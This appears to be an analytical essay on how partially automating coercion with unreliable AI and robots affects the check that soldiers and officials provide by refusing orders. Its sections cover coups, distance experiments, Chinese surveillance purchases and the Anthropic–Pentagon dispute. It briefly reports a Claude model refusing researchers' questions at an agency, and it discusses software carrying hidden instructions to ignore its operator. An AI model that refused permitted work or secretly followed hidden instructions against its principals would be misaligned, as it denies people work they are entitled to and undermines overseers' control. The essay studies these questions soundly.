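Coups are the best-studied case of soldiers watching one another. In *Seizing Power*, Singh draws on 300 hours of interviews with participants and a dataset of 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer wants to do what he expects the other officers to do. He rejects the views that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger side, or a kind of election, won by the more popular side.

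According to War on the Rocks, most of the officers told Singh that they had backed the likely winner whatever their own politics, partly because they felt responsible for their men. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that they can do this by seizing the main radio station and persuading the rest of the military that nearly everyone already supports the coup. Singh calls this "making a fact". Australian Outlook's review of Singh's book notes that senior officers succeed more often. Their rank presumably makes such a bluff easier to believe.

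Romania in December 1989 fits this account. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* describes how the regular army reluctantly repressed the uprising until it realised that the regime could not be saved. The soldiers were reluctant from the start, but they stopped only when they no longer expected the regime to survive.

If Singh is right, a few machines might be more useful to a ruler than their firepower suggests. They could hold the television station through the first hours, while officers elsewhere were deciding what to do, and an officer who saw the president still broadcasting might conclude that the president would win. But machines are weaker evidence of support than soldiers. When a battalion guards the station, other officers learn that the ruler holds the building and that several hundred of their colleagues have taken his side. When robots guard it, they learn only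 that he holds the building, or perhaps only that someone, not necessarily the ruler, has the robots' passwords.

Machines that worked on a single evening, even by luck, could discourage refusal for years. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* models officers who join a coup only if they expect others to. When a regime survives an attempt, officers learn that it is fairly strong. Afterwards they may never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others to do nothing. This is only one of the model's possible outcomes. If the machines failed publicly, that would instead encourage refusal.

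### Why the check may already be weaker

If an order needs six of ten units to succeed and all ten are human, opponents can stop it by persuading any five to refuse. If four of the units are replaced by machines that each work 70 per cent of the time, the order still succeeds about 65 per cent of the time when three of the six human units refuse, and 24 per cent of the time when four do. To be certain of stopping it, opponents must still persuade five units, but that is now five-sixths of the human units instead of half.

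Soldiers may also get fewer chances to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could let a state predict unrest and suppress it before it puts real pressure on the government. If no crowd forms, soldiers never have to decide whether to fire on one, and they never see each other hesitate.

Machines can weaken soldiers' bargaining position even if they are never used. Suppose a ruler loses 100 units of whatever he values if an order is not carried out. If only soldiers can carry it out, he should be willing to make concessions worth up to 100 to get them to obey. If he has machines that would succeed 70 per cent of the time, he loses 30 on average when soldiers refuse, so he should concede no more than 30. Soldiers who know this may not refuse. The threat to use the machines is credible only if he would carry it out, which depends on how much harm their errors would do him.

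Automation also tends to split a job into pieces. One person maintains a database, software picks a name, someone else confirms an address, and a driver moves a prisoner between buildings. None of these people is given the whole order, so none has an obvious moment to refuse it.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In the studies that Stanley Milgram described in *Obedience to Authority* (1974), volunteers believed they were giving a man increasingly strong electric shocks, though he was an actor and felt nothing. When they could hear his protests from the next room, 25 of 40 went on to the highest voltage. When someone else pressed the switch and the volunteer did only a supporting task, 37 of 40 stayed to the end.

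The number of volunteers who gave the maximum shock also fell as they got closer to the victim, to 16 of 40 when he sat in the same room and to 12 of 40 when they had to force his hand onto a metal plate.

Milgram's most relevant result for a mixed force is probably that only 4 of 40 participants continued giving shocks to the end when two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on. A soldier working next to a machine never gets that example from it. But Milgram's participants were strangers who spent an hour in a laboratory and could leave without punishment, and some may have doubted that the shocks were real.

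Ethical rules make such experiments very hard to repeat, so psychologists have turned to insects. The German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft describes researchers who told participants to grind live bugs in a coffee grinder secretly altered so that no bugs died. Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier* reports a study by Abraham Rutchick and colleagues that used ladybirds and a similar fake machine. Participants in the same room as the insects chose to kill fewer than participants who operated the machine remotely. Believing that the machine was in another state rather than another room made no significant difference.

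If that carried over to people, a ruler would get most of the effect by moving his men from the street to an office, and would gain little more by moving them to another city. Whether it carries over is very uncertain, as Pacific Standard itself says, because killing a ladybird is nothing like killing a person.

Nautilus' *How We're Becoming Bigger Jerks Online* describes three experiments in which people divided money more selfishly when their partner's face was blurred. The researchers think this is because blurring depersonalises the partner. Screens could therefore make enforcers more or less willing to harm someone, depending on how much of the person they show. A drone operator who has watched a man play with his children for a week may find it harder to kill him than an artilleryman who never sees him.

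Automation usually changes both what an enforcer does and how far he is from the victim, and the effects of these changes are easy to confuse. People judge pushing a man off a bridge differently from pulling a lever that diverts a train towards him, but pushing involves both a different movement and a closer victim. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes an attempt by Federica Alfeo and colleagues to separate the effects of action and distance. Their participants judged imaginary cases, though, so the results are weak evidence of how a policeman would use an approval button.

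### Why the check may survive

In the ten-unit model, the remaining soldiers gain almost no power as others are replaced, because the machines can do the same job. This contradicts the common reply that each person matters more when fewer remain. When all the units are human and independent, a single unit's choice decides the outcome 25 per cent of the time. The figure is 26 per cent with four machines and 20 per cent with eight.

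The reply is much better when the remaining people do something no machine is allowed to do. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was supposed to notify the leadership, but he distrusted the system and reported a false alarm. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, suggest that his decision can count as disobedience, and ask whether military AI systems could permit anything like it.

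Petrov had this power because the machine did the monitoring and he alone passed on its warnings. He used it because he thought the machine was unreliable, and an officer with a better system might have believed a false alarm. A check that depends on one person fails if the wrong person is on duty. Suppose ten officials must each approve an order, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that at least one refuses is 65 per cent. If software replaces eight of them, that chance drops to 19 per cent, even though either of the remaining two can still block the order alone.

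Machine errors might also make the remaining soldiers less willing to obey. A robot that shoots a child on camera could disgust them all at once, and they may not want to share the blame. In the version of the model with four machines and six independent human units, the ruler is back at his original 38 per cent if the machines' mistakes lower each human unit's chance of complying from 50 to about 37 per cent.

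The opposite change has just as large an effect. If the machines convince soldiers that the ruler will win, and compliance rises from 50 to 60 per cent, the order succeeds 73 per cent of the time instead of 58. If compliance falls to 40 per cent, success drops to 42. The machines' effect on soldiers' expectations can therefore matter nearly as much as the work the machines do. We can't tell from the record of wrongful arrests and indiscriminate shelling which way those expectations would move, since violence sometimes provoked resistance and sometimes suppressed it.

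Machines also add new people who can refuse, because someone has to maintain them. Suppose one crew of technicians keeps all four machines running, and the crew is no more willing than the soldiers. If the crew stays at home, the machines don't work, and the order succeeds only if all six human units comply. The order then has a 30 per cent chance of success once both possibilities for the crew are counted, which is worse than with no machines. The machines help the ruler only if the crew's chance of turning up is above about 64 per cent. He therefore needs a reliable crew as well as the machines, though he could probably get one by choosing a small and loyal staff.

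Soldiers can see the machines arriving, and if they expect to lose their jobs and influence, they have a reason to move against the ruler while he still depends on them. He could promise to keep them on, but they have little reason to believe him, because breaking that promise will get easier every year. Partial replacement may therefore be most dangerous for him near the beginning, when he has alarmed his soldiers but can't yet do without them.

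### What nobody has measured

No study seems to compare how often members of a force refused orders before and after machines took over part of its work. The experiments on distance show how individuals treat actors, insects and, in money games, strangers. They don't show how a battalion behaves, and none of them paired a reluctant soldier with a working robot.

Research on surveillance comes closer to real coercion, but it doesn't measure whether enforcers refuse orders. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the systems spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government that can identify its strongest opponents has less need to buy off everyone else.

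In those counties, surveillance replaced concessions more than it replaced force, and people still had to make the additional arrests. Xu did not measure refusal, but surveillance may make it less likely by changing what enforcers have to do. Two policemen who collect one activist from his flat at night face no crowd and can't see whether other policemen are refusing elsewhere. That order is much easier to obey than an order to fire into a square. A ruler who gave more orders of this kind could get more obedience from the same people.

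The closest case is the Michigan unemployment office, where MiDAS, a very unreliable automated system, took over fraud findings from staff who had been reluctant to make them. This weakened ordinary employees' power to withhold those findings. But no employee risked arrest for objecting, no claimant could fight back on the spot, and the system did not have to work at a particular time. Nobody knows whether such an unreliable machine would have the same effect on soldiers.

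## Do autocracies accept unreliable automated coercion sooner than democracies?

Faulty machines can weaken soldiers' power to refuse orders only if a government is willing to use those machines. Autocrats seem likely to use them first. Courts, newspapers and elections seldom hold autocrats accountable for wronging people, so they can start with a less accurate tool than a democracy could.

The earlier rule for acting on a flag shows how large the difference could be. Suppose a wrongful arrest costs the government 1 for the cell and guards, and does the victim harm worth 30. The government bears a share v of that harm through lawsuits, bad press and lost votes, so C_FP is 1 + 30v. If the government loses 10 by missing a real target, a democracy that bears half the harm needs a precision of 16/26, or 62 per cent, to act on a flag. An autocracy that bears 5 per cent of it needs only 2.5/12.5,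 or 20 per cent.

An autocrat may also lose more from a miss, because a deposed dictator may go to prison or die, while a democratic leader who loses power usually returns to private life. If the autocrat's loss from a miss is set at 40, the precision he needs falls to 6 per cent.

### Police purchases after unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied what Chinese police bought after local unrest. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. Of these contracts, 28,023 were between public security bodies, such as the police, and makers of facial recognition software. The researchers then checked whether each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, bought more in the quarter after unrest.

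After unrest rose by one standard deviation, about 18 events, contracts rose by about 0.20 standard deviations. That is roughly 0.7 extra contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 per prefecture each quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

A fast-growing city might have both more unrest and more money for software. To account for this, Beraja and colleagues looked only at the unrest predicted by the weather, which affects whether people protest on days when others are protesting elsewhere. They estimated a larger effect this way, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But their method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24.

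It is harder to tell whether the software then reduced unrest, because places with more unrest buy more of it. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether weather that favours protest increased unrest less where police already owned more AI. One standard deviation more AI reduced the weather's effect by about a quarter, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from almost nothing to about half. Where police had also bought surveillance cameras, the coefficients imply a reduction of about 60 per cent. AI bought by schools, hospitals and public banks made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or better-run local governments.

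Police departments that bought the software also hired fewer people a year later, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs. This is rare direct evidence of software replacing police, although it concerns patrols rather than riot squads.

The study covers no democracies and reports no error rates, so it can't show that China accepted worse tools than a democracy would have. London's police also stepped up their use of facial recognition during the 2024 riots. The Chinese purchases are equally consistent with a government that doesn't mind false positives and with one that buys whatever seems to work when it is frightened.

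### Which countries buy surveillance AI?

Comparisons between countries show a smaller lead for autocracies than the theory predicts. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, including 51 per cent of advanced democracies, 37 per cent of closed autocracies and about 41 per cent of the countries in between. Wealth probably explains much of this, since rich countries can afford more technology and many are democracies.

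*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists as *AI-tocracy*, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. It found no such pattern in AI imports from the United States or in imports of other advanced technologies from China. This supports the idea that threatened autocrats want such tools more, but China may also offer them better terms or sell to governments that American firms avoid.

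Both studies record whether a country has the technology, so a democracy that uses face matching at passport gates can look the same in the data as a dictatorship that uses it to arrest protesters. Neither study records how often the tools were wrong or what the police did with a match, so neither directly measures how much error governments accept.

### Why an autocrat might wait

An autocrat who replaces his soldiers with machines has to trust their makers. He can watch an officer for twenty years and promote him only if he seems loyal, but he can't easily tell whether software contains a hidden instruction to ignore him on a particular day. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Veitch (2025) argues that authoritarian states are just as vulnerable as democracies to AI that acts autonomously, partly because an algorithm has no reason to fear punishment. The argument is theoretical, and Veitch doesn't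 show that any dictator has turned down a tool for this reason.

A ruler has less to worry about when he has power over the company that supplies his software. Beraja and colleagues note that even China's most successful entrepreneurs have no secure protection from the state, so a Chinese company has strong reasons not to act against its government. A small dictatorship that imports its software lacks this power over its supplier.

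Loyal people may also be cheap. Suppose a machine that does one policeman's work costs $20,000 a year. A rich democracy that pays an officer $80,000 would save $60,000 by using the machine, while a poor autocracy that pays him $5,000 would spend $15,000 more. The autocrat would buy it only if he valued its obedience at more than $15,000 a year. A ruler whose forces have just obeyed him, as Iran's did in January 2026, has less reason to pay extra.

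In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that AI trained on bad information could make dictators' decisions worse. A democratic government can learn from elections, open debate and a free press that it has misunderstood its citizens. In an autocracy, frightened people hide their opinions and officials report what their superiors want to hear. Software that learns from such data may repeat the regime's assumptions while seeming to confirm them.

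Repression can therefore make the tool that guides it less precise. In the imaginary country with 10,000 opponents among ten million people, suppose the tool finds only the 6,000 opponents who reveal something online. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, its precision is 5.7 per cent. If only 2,000 opponents still reveal anything after a year of arrests, its precision falls to 2 per cent, even though the software and the number of opponents have not changed.

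Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin describe a related trap in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023). In their model, repression makes a ruler safer for now but gives him more to fear if he loses power. He therefore values loyalty over competence in his subordinates, who then give him worse advice. Bad decisions and repression reinforce each other. If the same subordinates had to test his robots, they could miss faults or be afraid to report them.

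These information problems make an autocrat's tools less reliable, but they wouldn't necessarily delay their adoption. If nobody tells him about a tool's errors, he may adopt it sooner because he believes it works well. He has a reason to wait only if he distrusts the machines or human labour is cheap.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in the United States shows how a democracy handled both unreliability and distrust. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department asked Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance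 of Americans. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the company's reasons on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be critical to national defence, and said the department had not accepted the company's offer of joint research to make the systems more reliable. He also argued that, without proper oversight, they could not be trusted to show the critical judgement of professional troops. Better accuracy would answer his objection about reliability, but not necessarily the one about judgement and oversight.

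He objected to domestic surveillance mostly because AI would be too good at it, since it can combine scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. The statement doesn't give an error rate for either use, or one at which Anthropic would change its mind.

The department and Anthropic were mainly arguing about who should decide when a machine is reliable enough. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI for weapons that operated without human involvement, so it didn't defend the reliability of such weapons. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* likewise reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers "would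 never hold any veto power".

The department also had a practical worry. An official later testified that Anthropic had suggested in December that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to do that during an attack. But the limits were only contractual. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it.

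On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, and that no military contractor could do business with it. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote in April that the company's refusal to authorise the two uses had prompted the designation.

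Two courts then reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The law in that case allows a designation when an "adversary" might sabotage a system, and the judge found no sign that Anthropic would. She noted that the day after the department formally designated the company a risk, it told the company in contract talks that "we are very close here."

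On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that this law, as the majority read it, requires no bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government had shown that Claude once refused to answer researchers' questions at another agency, and the majority accepted as reasonable its fear that a refusal during operations could cost lives.

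This ruling bears on the refusal check because, to the customer, a model that declines a task has failed to do the job, whether it declined on principle or because of a fault. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge in the majority called the model "unpredictable" at the hearing and the other called it a "black box". If the ruling stands, a department could presumably use the same law to exclude a supplier whose AI refuses orders that the supplier considers illegal and the department considers lawful. That would give developers a strong commercial reason not to build law-following AI for the military.

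On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to the request, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

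A company in Beijing or Moscow could hardly have criticised the defence ministry in public, sued it and won in even one court. But the American military lost very little from the refusal, because OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. A supplier's refusal works as a check only if the other suppliers refuse too. If each of four companies independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse is only 41 per cent.

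### What Directive 3000.09 requires

An "all lawful uses" clause leaves the military bound by the law and by its own policies. The main policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version, which applied when the dispute began, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not ban weapons that choose and attack targets on their own.

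The directive requires far more testing than MiDAS received. Developers must verify the hardware and software, then test the weapon in realistic conditions. They must show that it works as expected against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, so average scores from ordinary exercises would not be enough. The weapon must stay within the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or ask an operator before continuing. It must also be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended attacks. Changes to the system require further testing.

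Senior officials generally have to approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development and again before the military fields it. Some types are exempt, including certain weapons that defend bases or ships under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need.

The directive sets no maximum error rate, so officials could approve a weapon that is wrong one time in 50 or one time in 50,000. It also doesn't cover unarmed platforms such as surveillance drones. And because it is the department's own policy, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. Anthropic wanted a limit that its customer couldn't change alone, while the department wanted to keep control of the standard. The American position was therefore stricter on paper than "any lawful use" suggests, but easier to change than a law.

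### Regime, war or target?

The opening example can also include war and the target's legal status. Suppose war raises the loss caused by a miss from 10 to 40, and that a democratic government bears only 5 per cent of the harm to a foreigner, because foreigners can't vote and seldom reach its courts.

| Who the government might wrongly seize | Share of harm that comes back | Cost of a miss | Precision needed |
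|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen of a democracy in peacetime | 50% | 10 | 62% |
| A citizen of a democracy at war | 50% | 40 | 29% |
| A foreigner, by a democracy in peacetime | 5% | 10 | 20% |
| A foreigner, by a democracy at war | 5% | 40 | 6% |
| An autocrat's subject in quiet times | 5% | 10 | 20% |
| An autocrat's subject when the ruler fears for his life | 5% | 40 | 6% |

These invented numbers illustrate how a democracy could treat foreigners just as an autocrat treats his subjects, and real cases suggest that this happens. Democracies have demanded high accuracy from cameras on London's streets but accepted fraud findings against benefit claimants that were mostly wrong. American immigration agents reportedly treated an app's match as definitive, and Israeli officers reportedly approved a target list that they believed was wrong about one person in ten. Autocrats also distinguish between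 targets. Stalin's officials, for example, tried to spare soldiers' families during the kulak campaign.

Anthropic made the same distinction between foreign and domestic surveillance. Its terms for the military already allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei wrote that he supported lawful foreign intelligence work but refused to support domestic surveillance. A foreigner whom the software wrongly identifies as a threat may suffer as much as an American would, but the limit on domestic surveillance does not protect him.

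War also matters. Ukraine, a democracy, quickly put AI guidance into its attack drones because jamming was defeating its pilots. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Anthropic designation, it stressed that the country was in an active military conflict. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military said people still made the final decisions. But the effect of war is hard to separate from the effect of the targets' legal status, because most of the people a country targets in war are foreigners.

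A US case from 1942, which involved no AI, comes close to separating the effect of war from the effect of targeting an unpopular minority. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from the West Coast and held most of them in camps. About two-thirds were American citizens. A federal commission later found no documented case of espionage or sabotage by any Japanese American there, so if the policy was meant to catch spies, its precision was close to zero. The government did nothing on that scale to the far larger number of Americans of German and Italian descent, although the country was also at war with Germany and Italy. The war made the policy possible, but it doesn't explain why the government chose this group. Citizenship didn't protect those who had it, because Japanese Americans were a small and unpopular minority and the Supreme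 Court upheld their removal.

The best predictor of how much error a government will tolerate therefore seems to be whether the people it wrongly targets can hold it accountable. Legal status is a useful guide, since migrants and foreigners usually can't, but citizens who depend on benefits or belong to a despised minority may be nearly as vulnerable. War is the second-best predictor, because it makes missed threats more dangerous and leaves less time for testing. Regime type on its own predicts less than either. This ranking rests on a handful of cases, most of which are well known because something went badly wrong, so a systematic comparison could change it.

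Regime type still affects how many people a government can treat this way and for how long. An autocrat can extend the treatment of a minority to the whole population. He can also remove courts and newspapers like those that helped end the welfare scandals, and they are among the first institutions he can remove.
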